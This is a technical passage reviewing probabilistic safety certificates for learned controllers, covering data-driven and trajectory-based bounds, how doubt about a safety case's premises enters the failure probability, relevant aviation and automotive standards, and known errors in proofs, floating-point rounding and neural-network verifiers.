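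Wu and colleagues question the use of Chebyshev's inequality in this and related work. The inequality applies to a function chosen before anyone sees the data, but these methods use the same data to choose the certificate. The search therefore favours functions whose sample averages happen to fall below their true averages. Similarly, if 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the one with the most heads will probably have landed heads every time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the step needs further justification. Until someone supplies it, the confidence figures from these methods are in doubt.

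### Certificates from whole trajectories

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) avoids the need for Lipschitz constants by treating a whole trajectory as one sample. The starting states are independent random draws, and the system runs for T steps from each. A neural network V must be at most 0 on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. At each step of a sampled trajectory, V must rise by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. A trajectory that meets this limit cannot reach the unsafe set within T steps.

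Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the number of weights does not limit how many samples influence the result. The training algorithm instead keeps a list of trajectories, called a compression set, that would produce the same network on their own. A new trajectory that violated the conditions would change this list if it were added to the training data, and such a change is less likely when the list is short. The bound ε depends only on the length of the list, the number of trajectories and β, and not on the number of state variables.

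In the experiments, Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 99.999 percent. For a system with two variables and a horizon of 100 steps, they proved that at most 4.4 percent of new trajectories violate the conditions, and training took about two hours. For an eight-variable system whose initial and unsafe sets were easy to separate, the bound was 1.9 percent and training took 0.28 seconds. They checked the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets only at densely spaced points, so a complete proof would also need an exhaustive check of those sets.

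They also compared these bounds with counting failures among the same trajectories. If none of N independent runs fails, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where (1 − ε)ᴺ = β. Counting gave a bound of 1.1 percent for both systems within seconds. In a variant where some starting states lead to failure, the certificate gave a bound of 38.7 percent after nine hours, while counting gave 3.8 percent after four seconds. The observed failure rate was 1.3 percent.

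The learned certificate was therefore weaker evidence about how often the system fails than the runs used to train it. A certificate proved from a model extends the evidence to starting states that nobody has tried, but this one covers only new draws from the same distribution, which counting failures in the training runs also covers. Rickard and colleagues consider the learned certificate useful for other purposes, such as designing controllers.

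In continuous time, a trajectory could enter and leave the unsafe set between two measurements. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) rules this out by tightening the limit on the certificate's rise. The extra margin grows with the time between measurements, and calculating it requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the certificate.

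### Testing a finished certificate

The counting test also works for certificates from any other source, as long as the runs are fresh. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the version that allows for failures. If k of N runs from random starting states fail, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

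where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure probability is ε.

Wang and colleagues applied this to neural certificates for a small simulated race car, some of which took 66 observations as input, including distances from a laser scanner. They ran a million two-second simulations, with ε = 0.01 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. The regions that passed covered 21 to 51 percent of the drivable states, depending on the training method. At these settings, a region could pass with more than 9,300 failed runs. A million runs without a failure would have supported a bound of about 2 in 100,000.

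Conformal prediction reaches similar conclusions by ranking. Each run gets a score that is higher the closer the run comes to the unsafe set. If 999 old runs and one new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the highest score. This probability is an average over possible sets of old runs as well as over the new run, so 999 safe runs don't establish that the controller fails at most once in 1,000 runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) distinguishes this average from the coverage probability for a fixed set of old runs, which follows a Beta distribution. In this example, the chance that a new run exceeds all the old scores is above 1 in 1,000 for 37 percent of such sets. An upper bound on that chance with 99.9 percent confidence is 0.69 percent, about seven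 times the average.

Successive measurements from one run are usually not exchangeable. *Neural Barriers* calls exchangeability a strong assumption for time series and uses a weighted form of conformal prediction instead.

Other work tests the certificate's conditions at random states instead of testing complete runs. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) validates learned barrier functions this way, and *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses sampled states to calculate a safety margin for the certificate. The results are harder to turn into a claim about failures because a system does not visit its states uniformly. In the earlier example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the states with |x| < 0.02 make up 1 percent of the safe range, but the system spends about 7 percent of its time there. A condition that holds at 99 percent of uniformly drawn states can therefore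 fail somewhere on almost every long run.

### More dimensions for a weaker guarantee

Like the grid check, methods that sample single states need exponentially more data as the dimension grows. Rickard and colleagues compared their two trajectory methods with an earlier single-state method that uses Lipschitz constants to prove that no trajectory fails in systems without noise.

| System | Single states and Lipschitz constants | Whole trajectories |
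|---|---|---|
| DC motor, 2 variables | 257,149 samples: no failures, 99% confidence | 1,000 trajectories: at most 1% fail, 99% confidence |
| Jet engine in continuous time, 2 variables | 257,149 samples: no failures, 99% confidence | 1,000 trajectories: at most 1.5% fail, 99% confidence |
| Nonlinear system, 4 variables | 10¹⁹ samples: confidence practically zero | 1,000 trajectories: at most 2% fail, 99.999% confidence |

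With two variables, the larger number of samples gives a much stronger result, which covers every starting state, whereas the trajectory bound, like a test result, is only an average over starting states. The stronger result already can't be obtained with four variables, so only the trajectory bound is available.

The trajectory methods also need large amounts of data, as ordinary tests do. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ with 99.999 percent confidence takes at least 11.5 million independent runs. The logarithmic certificates in the previous section reached 10⁻⁶ without any runs of a physical machine, but only under the assumption that the model was exact.

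## The argument from a certificate to a safety claim

The exactness of the model is only one of the assumptions that connect a certificate to a safety claim. Suppose a verifier has proved that B is a barrier certificate with bound p for every permitted starting state. The safety case needs the claim that the deployed system causes harm with probability at most p per mission, where a mission is one period of operation, such as a delivery flight or an hour of balancing. That claim follows from six premises:

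1. The theorem is sound: any function that meets the certificate's conditions does bound the probability of entering the unsafe set.
2. The verifier checked the conditions correctly, so B meets them at every state they cover.
3. The dynamics f and the disturbance distribution d describe the deployed machine and its surroundings.
4. The unsafe set covers the harms: the machine cannot cause harm without first entering it.
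5. Every mission starts in the initial set and ends within the horizon.
6. The controller that runs on the machine is the one in the proof.

If the theorem is sound and the check was correct, the model enters the unsafe set with probability at most p. The same bound holds for the machine if it behaves like the model, runs the verified controller and starts where the proof allows. Harm requires entering the unsafe set, so the probability of harm is also at most p.

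Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step of a safety case to be deductive. They argue that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the higher one, the step is either fallacious or missing a premise. They also keep complex mathematics out of the argument. A tool does the calculation, and its result enters the case as evidence. Conditions such as the fidelity of the model or the reliability of the tool become side-claims, which need their own support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

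The premise about the unsafe set is false for any machine that can hurt someone without entering that set. For example, a drone's battery can catch fire while the drone is where it should be. The safety case then has to limit the certificate's claim to collisions, treat fire in a separate branch, and add the probabilities of collision and fire.

### The evidence for each premise

The theorem needs a proof that reviewers have examined or a proof assistant has checked. It also needs an explicit comparison of its assumptions with the system, including whether the disturbances are independent and which event ends the process.

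As evidence of the check, the developer can supply the verifier's output, version and settings. For such evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. Here, the first claim is that the verifier reported success for a particular file, and the second is that B meets its conditions at every state. Inferring the second from the first requires grounds for trusting the verifier, such as agreement with a second program that another team wrote.

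Evidence about the model has to come from the machine itself. Engineers can compare predicted and measured states over the full range of speeds, loads and weather in which the machine will work, and measure delays in its sensors and motors. Recordings used to fit the model cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

The evidence for the unsafe set is a hazard analysis. Feakins and colleagues write that safety engineers first define the system and its context, then identify the hazards, or potential sources of harm. A record that the team diligently applied an accepted method can support the claim that the list of hazards is complete, but no theorem can prove it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the computer scientist Cliff Jones's point that mathematics can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification does anything useful.

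Software can enforce the conditions on operation by blocking a start unless the measured state lies inside the initial set by more than the measurement error, and by ending the mission when the horizon runs out. A mistake in the theorem would affect every mission, whereas a bad start may happen in one mission in 10,000. Operators can count bad starts and so express this part of the doubt as a measured frequency.

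To show that the right controller is running, the developer can compare a cryptographic checksum of the weights on the machine with that of the verified file. The program that evaluates the weights matters too. If it rounds them to eight bits to suit a small processor, it computes a different function from the one in the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar condition for conventional software, where engineers may have to measure test coverage on the executable code rather than the source code.

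### How doubt enters the bound

Nobody can be certain of all six premises. Harm either occurs while they are all true or occurs while at least one is false, so

P(harm) ≤ p + P(some premise is false).

The two terms describe different kinds of uncertainty. The bound p concerns chance events, such as gusts and knocks. The other probability expresses the assessor's uncertainty about facts that are already settled. For example, B either meets its conditions or does not, so a "1 percent chance" that it does not is a degree of belief.

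With p = 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent doubt, the right-hand side is 1.0001 percent, so the evidence supports a bound about 10,000 times weaker than the proved one. A proof with p = 10⁻⁹ would lower the right-hand side only to 1.0000001 percent.

A degree of belief can be added to a proved number, as an example from Strigini (2025), *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10 percent have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model, with no further information, accepts a risk of about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the models whose certification was wrong.

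Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive the same kind of bound from a single statement by an expert. If the expert believes with confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and says nothing else, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most x + y − xy. An expert who claims 10⁻⁴ therefore needs 99.91 percent confidence to support a bound of 10⁻³. By the same formula, a certificate for 10⁻⁶ supports a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ only if the combined doubt about its premises is no more than about one in a million. Measurements of a drone's aerodynamics seem very unlikely to justify so little doubt.

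These bounds assume that a false premise makes harm certain, which is usually far too pessimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace certainty with an upper limit q_H on the failure probability if the main claim is wrong. If δ is the doubt, the bound becomes

(1 − δ) · p + δ · q_H.

In their example, a claim of 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence and a q_H of 10⁻³ gives a total of about 10⁻⁵. The evidence for q_H must not depend on the premises in doubt. For a delivery drone, it might come from a separate parachute system and a route over empty fields. A fall-back claim of 10⁻³ is modest, but with a 10⁻⁶ certificate and 1 percent doubt, it lowers the total from 1 percent to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which no improvement to the certificate could do.

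The total doubt about the six premises is at most the sum of the individual doubts, whether or not they are independent. Keeping that sum below 1 percent requires an average doubt of less than 0.17 percent per premise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in a fragment of a safety case arguing that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each.

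Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts in this way, but their 2025 report no longer recommends it for general use, because the resulting confidence is very low and hardly depends on how the argument is built. They still consider the method right for some kinds of step. The step from the six premises seems to be one of them, since the claim depends on every premise and none can make up for another.

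Within a single premise, however, different lines of evidence can support each other. If testing leaves 5 percent doubt about a claim and static analysis, which examines code without running it, leaves 10 percent, together they leave 0.5 percent, provided that they fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the resulting 99.5 percent by the confidence in that independence. If this is only 90 percent, the product is about 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. The rule is overcautious, but it shows how much the benefit of a second verifier would depend on its independence from the first.

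A developer can also accept a larger p in return for less doubt. Suppose that proving the certificate for a wider range of gusts raises p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ but reduces the total doubt from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The supported bound falls from 1 percent to 0.11 percent.

British regulators similarly accepted a weaker claim for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount. The reactor's software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be justified for a simpler hardware system. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and extensive testing later supported the weaker figure.

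### How failure-free missions reduce the doubt

Tests on the real machine can shrink the second term quickly. A single harmless mission rules out a false premise that would make harm certain, but if a false premise caused harm in one mission in a thousand, there would still be a 37 percent chance of 1,000 harmless missions in a row. As the harmless record grows, the false premises that remain plausible are those that cause harm less often.

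Conservative Bayesian inference turns this into a bound. Let δ be the doubt before testing and q the probability of harm per mission if the claimed bound is wrong. By Bayes' rule, after n harmless missions the probability of harm in the next one is

A certificate bounds the probability of failure for a model of the system, so a safety claim about the deployed controller also depends on whether the proof's assumptions hold in operation. Let δ be the probability that they don't. Suppose each run fails with probability p if the assumptions hold and q if they don't, and that runs are independent in either case. After n runs without a failure, the probability that the next run fails is

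[(1 − δ) · p · (1 − p)ⁿ + δ · q · (1 − q)ⁿ] / [(1 − δ) · (1 − p)ⁿ + δ · (1 − q)ⁿ].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes the result largest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues prove that no other belief consistent with the expert's statement gives a higher probability. When the doubt is small and the record is long, the worst q is about 1/n, and the doubt adds about 0.37 · δ/n to the bound. The table applies the formula to three certificates.

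| Harmless missions | p = 10⁻⁶, doubt 1% | p = 10⁻⁹, doubt 1% | p = 10⁻⁶, doubt 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the first hundred missions, making the proof a thousand times stronger barely changes the bound, while reducing doubt tenfold improves it almost tenfold. The stronger proof makes a large difference only after several thousand missions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make the same point about systems in early operation. Fall-back claims, by contrast, matter most early on. A q_H of 10⁻³ helps greatly at the start but hardly at all after about 1,000 missions, because by then the record alone has reduced the worst q to 10⁻³.

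The calculation assumes that the missions are independent, that they represent later use and that someone would notice every failure. If the model is wrong only in frost, no number of summer flights will reveal the error, and neither will simulations, because they share the model's errors.

If missions are not independent, a longer record of success can reduce confidence in the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who cannot rule out that missions all succeed or fail together, with a failure probability just above the required limit. Under perfect correlation, one success guarantees all the others, so a very long record without failures is more probable in this case than if missions are independent and have a small failure probability. As the record grows, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the limit eventually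 falls. The assessor can avoid this result by giving some probability to the software having no faults.

Another mistake is to treat statistical confidence as a degree of belief. In an example from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, a system that survives 4,602 test demands has a failure probability below 10⁻³ with 99 percent confidence. In the frequentist sense, this means that a system with a failure probability above 10⁻³ would pass such a test at most about 1 percent of the time. That 1 percent should not be entered in the formula as doubt, because the probability that this system is above the limit also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. An assessor who thought that 90 percent of such systems fail 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, and that the rest never fail, should still have 5.4 percent doubt after the test.

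The same applies to the confidence 1 − β of a certificate learned from data. An assessor has to convert this confidence into a degree of belief, using the data and an explicit prior, before adding the remaining doubt to that from other sources.

### Compared with testing alone

As with the pendulum, testing alone takes about three million failure-free missions to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with 95 percent confidence. With a 10⁻⁶ certificate and 1 percent doubt about its premises, about 3,700 harmless missions bring the probability of harm in the next mission below 2 × 10⁻⁶. These figures are not directly comparable, since one is a confidence limit and the other an average over the assessor's beliefs. The reduction in testing is still large, but it depends entirely on the assessor being 99 percent sure of the premises before the tests begin, and it is justified only if the evidence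 supports that belief.

Commercial aviation relies on prior confidence for the same reason. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that lifetime at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, which requires a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 percent. Testing alone would therefore take about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. An assessor who is already 95 percent confident that the system has no critical faults can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as it has been tested.

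A certificate can supply part of that prior confidence before the machine has run, even for starting states too dangerous to test. An assessor can also use its premises to identify the remaining doubts and decide which measurement would reduce them most. Tests check all the premises at once, including unstated ones, so a single crash shows that something in the argument is wrong, even if the engineers don't yet know what.

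### From one mission to a fleet

A failure probability that is acceptable for one mission may be too high for a fleet that flies a million. With p = 10⁻⁶, such a fleet can have one failure on average, which leaves only a 37 percent chance of having none, even if all six premises are true.

This is a disadvantage compared with the argument that Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give for aircraft software. Software without faults never fails, so if p_nf is the probability that it has none, the probability of surviving n flights is

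p_nf + (1 − p_nf) · (1 − p_F)ⁿ,

where p_F is the failure probability per flight if the software is faulty. However large n becomes, this never drops below p_nf. For a barrier certificate with doubt δ, the corresponding term is (1 − δ) · (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks with every mission. A deterministic certificate, which excludes failure altogether, has p = 0 and keeps the constant floor.

Doubt about the premises, like the β of a certificate learned from data, is counted once rather than added for each mission, because a wrong model is wrong for the whole fleet. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the worst-case belief about the failure probability is different for one mission than for many. Suppose an operator has completed 1,000 harmless missions with the 10⁻⁶ certificate and 1 percent initial doubt, and plans 10,000 more. For the next single mission, the worst-case failure probability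 under a false premise is about 1 in 1,000. For the next 10,000 missions it is about 1 in 4,200 per mission, a lower rate that is more likely to have caused no harm in the first 1,000. The chance of any harm in the next 10,000 missions is then at most about 1.7 percent, of which the certificate's bound contributes 1 percentage point.

If the operator kept the value of 1 in 1,000, the answer would be 1.4 percent, which is too low. Compounding the one-mission bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ over 10,000 missions gives 4.6 percent, which is conservative but nearly three times too high. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) treats the general problem of finding the smallest probability of surviving m future demands, given a past record and partly specified beliefs.

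An operator can limit the consequences of a false premise by starting with a small deployment. Rushby and colleagues argue that aviation in effect does this. Flight tests before certification may include only about 1,000 flights, far too few to support a claim about 10⁸ flights. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those flights go well, they support the next, larger stage.

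*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this "bootstrapping" for self-driving vehicles, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative bound for a limited period ahead. It also describes ways to carry evidence over from one software version to the next, some of which assume that the new version is an improvement. A safety case for a retrained controller would need separate evidence for that assumption.

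Many safety targets are rates per hour. If a mission lasts D hours, a bound of p per mission corresponds to an average rate of p/D. A certified bound of 10⁻⁶ for a 20-minute delivery gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 3,000 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. Meeting that target would require a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per delivery. The average can also mislead if most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, because short flights then have a higher hourly rate than long ones with the same risk per flight.

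A bound proved over a short horizon weakens much more when it is converted to an hourly bound. The eight-variable quadrotor proof has a horizon of 0.2 seconds, and an hour contains 18,000 such periods. Even if each period had a bound of 10⁻⁶ and always ended in a permitted starting state for the next, the bound for an hour would be 1.8 percent.

Strigini gives the example of a requirement that an automated car cause at most one death in 10¹⁰ miles, which is 3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour. A certificate whose unsafe set contains all collisions could meet this requirement with a higher bound, because most collisions kill nobody. The safety case would then need data on how often collisions kill someone.

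### What standards and regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept arguments that do not rely on failure statistics. For complex designs, the US advisory circular AC 25.1309-1 and the software guideline DO-178C let developers claim the required dependability based on thorough design and validation, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal proofs to replace some tests of conventional software. These rules assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they cannot do for the weights of a trained network.

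SAE International and EUROCAE are still writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications prepare the industry for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but defer reinforcement learning. But EASA's proposed third concept paper extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human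 user may be remote or absent.

EASA has also examined formal methods in a project with the aerospace company Collins. *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help meet some of the agency's certification objectives by showing that a learned model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour. The test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. This network does not control anything, so the project did not have to prove what happens when a network's outputs affect its later inputs, as a barrier certificate must.

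ISO 26262 sets the rigour required for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles according to the level of risk. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but largely leaves the choice of evidence to the developer, so a certificate could be part of it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, meaning how much their outputs change when their inputs do. Robustness is a narrower property than the safety of a closed-loop system.

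Few standards require developers to quantify the doubt. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that risk assessment needs such a number. Four years later, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues found that standards generally did not address the question. IEC 61508, a general standard for programmable safety systems, set failure rates without indicating how confident anyone had to be in them. During a British study of nuclear safety software, someone suggested requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but by 2011 nobody had adopted the idea. Under such a standard, a developer could present p as the risk and leave out the larger term.

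No published safety case seems to rest on a barrier or supermartingale certificate, although many safety cases are confidential. The literature consists mainly of papers on methods. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys many of them and describes certificates as proofs that guarantee the safety and stability of a learned control system.

An informal essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, sketches a possible layered argument. The bottom layer is an operating system kernel with proofs that exclude certain software errors. Engineering data give failure rates for the sensors. A set of formal driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines conduct that does not cause accidents, and simple verified code blocks any neural network output that would break the rules. The conclusion holds only if the sensors work and other road users obey the law. The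 argument also counts only accidents that the car causes, so its unsafe set would leave out a crash in which another driver runs a red light. A regulator who counts all deaths would include that crash.

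## Whether the proof itself can be trusted

Two of the six premises are that the theorem is true and that the verifier checked the theorem's conditions correctly. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) likewise divides a proof into a general proof rule and a certificate that satisfies it. Researchers have found errors in both parts.

### A theorem that failed on Brownian motion

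An engineer using a control barrier function defines the safe set as the states where some function h is at least 0, and lets the controller take only actions that keep h from falling too fast. In a system without noise, it is enough for the rate of change of h to be at least −h. Then h(t) is at least h(0) · e⁻ᵗ, which, if h(0) is positive, shrinks towards 0 but never reaches it.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended the method to systems with noise. The paper appeared in its final form in 2021. One version, the zero-control barrier function, applies the same limit to the average rate of change of h:

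(∂h/∂x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + ½ · Tr(σ(x)ᵀ · (∂²h/∂x²) · σ(x)) ≥ −h(x) wherever h(x) > 0.

Here u is the action and σ sets the strength of the noise. Clark's theorem stated that if the controller always meets this condition, the system stays safe for ever with probability 1. Simulations of several agents avoiding collisions gave no sign of a problem.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false, using plain Brownian motion, dx = dW, and the function h(x) = x. The safe set is x ≥ 0. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x wherever x is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then implies that Brownian motion starting in the safe set never becomes negative. But Brownian motion starting at 1 has a 32 percent chance of crossing 0 by time 1, and it eventually crosses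 with probability 1. The condition restricts only the average of h, which can stay positive while individual runs fail.

Clark's proof compares h with a second process, U, which starts at a small level θ. U stays constant while h is above θ, but falls at the rate θ and receives the same noise as h while h is below θ. If h never fell below U, a maximal inequality similar to Ville's would make the probability of leaving the safe set arbitrarily small. Clark argues by induction that h never falls below U on any of the intervals between its successive crossings of θ.

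These intervals cover all of time only if the crossing times grow without limit. Once Brownian motion reaches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often within any period that follows, however short. As So and colleagues show, the crossing times in the list then all coincide. The intervals between them have length zero, so the induction does not get past that moment even after infinitely many steps.

Five later papers listed by So and colleagues used the guarantee. A safety case that cited one of them could have included a failure probability of 0 for a system that was certain to fail. Cao and colleagues found another gap in the literature on certificates, in the original definition of a RASM, and Wu and colleagues questioned the use of Chebyshev's inequality in data-driven certificates.

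Clark's paper also covers a second type, the reciprocal control barrier function B, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, as 1/h does. The paper's proof that the system then stays in the safe set with probability 1 used the same induction, but So and colleagues proved the result by another method. The result has a short proof if h has an upper limit. The average rise of B is then at most some constant c per unit of time, so the c-martingale argument applies, and B reaches a level K by time t with probability at most (B(x₀) + ct)/K. This bound tends to 0 as K grows. B must pass every level before the system can leave the safe set, so the system leaves with probability 0.

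With B = 1/h and noise of constant strength s in h, this guarantee requires the push away from the edge to grow roughly like s²/h as h approaches 0, but every real motor has limited force. A push that grows only like 1/√h also grows without limit, yet the system still reaches the edge with positive probability.

The correction also contains a small error. One lemma states that if the push is exactly s²/(2h), h stays a positive distance from 0, but in that case h comes arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, like the distance of a two-dimensional Brownian motion from its starting point. The system is still safe, but the error shows how easily such mistakes go unnoticed, even in work meant to check a proof.

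### Rounding in the verifier and in the controller

Certificate theorems are about real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating point, a number has about seven significant digits, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Rounding affects a certificate more when its values are larger. A RASM that proves a success probability of 99.9999 percent has to reach a million on the unsafe set, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can hide smaller changes. The logarithm of the certificate only has to reach 13.8, where the spacing is about one millionth.

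Interval arithmetic remains valid if the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Many verifiers have not rounded this way. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a pretrained network that contradict a verifier's results.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network itself runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that computes in exact fractions. The program certifies that changes of size up to ε to an image cannot change the network's answer if the winning class leads every other by more than L · ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸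 and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice.

Murray then altered a network that reads handwritten digits by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but in floating point the rounding errors from the large numbers remain. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual ε. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a change within ε that altered the network's answer. Altering a network for colour photographs in a similar way produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 percent of those issued.

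The grid check for neural certificates also relies on Lipschitz constants. A larger constant cannot account for rounding, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between arbitrarily close inputs. Murray therefore adds a separate bound on the rounding error. The same method works for a controller. If the computed action differs from the exact one by at most e at every state, the certificate's next value changes by at most L_V · L_f · e, and the verifier can add this amount to the margin τK.

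The bound e depends on the hardware and software, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden neurons that react to the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. One network classified 98.11 percent of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another, on a GPU, classified 0.11 percent correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent in batches of ten. None of the verifiers they tested caught every such network.

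These are deliberate attacks, and accidental differences should be far smaller, but a checksum of the weights would not detect either. The safety case also has to fix the processor, number format, software library and batch size, or use a bound e that covers all permitted combinations.

### False proofs from verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Their developers have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), several tools contradicted each other. Tools did not yet have to provide a counterexample when they reported a violation, so the organisers counted a tool's answer as wrong if it disagreed with all the others. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that one tool received 41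 penalties and gave no correct answers on an object-detection benchmark.

Tools now have to supply counterexamples, which the organisers run through the network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of 13 tools. The table shows the main-track results for six of them.

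| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate (early version) | 254 | 955 |

Some of these errors are missing counterexamples rather than false proofs, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. If errors were independent, a tool that made none on 3,108 problems could be said with 95 percent confidence to have an error rate below about one in 1,000. But errors cluster. 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58 came from a single benchmark of text classifiers. A clean record on other networks is therefore weak evidence that a tool will be reliable on a new type of network.

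*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for false proofs, using 26 small networks trained with 206 planted counterexamples that strong search methods failed to find. Three leading verifiers reported false proofs for some of these networks. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties when using one of its two search strategies. The two tools shared a library that mishandled certain averaging layers, an error its developers have since fixed. Before the fix, an assessor could have mistaken the tools' agreement for independent confirmation.

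The competition also includes neural safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 of these problems without error in 2026. But the tasks have no random disturbance, so they do not test the bound on an expected value that a supermartingale certificate needs.

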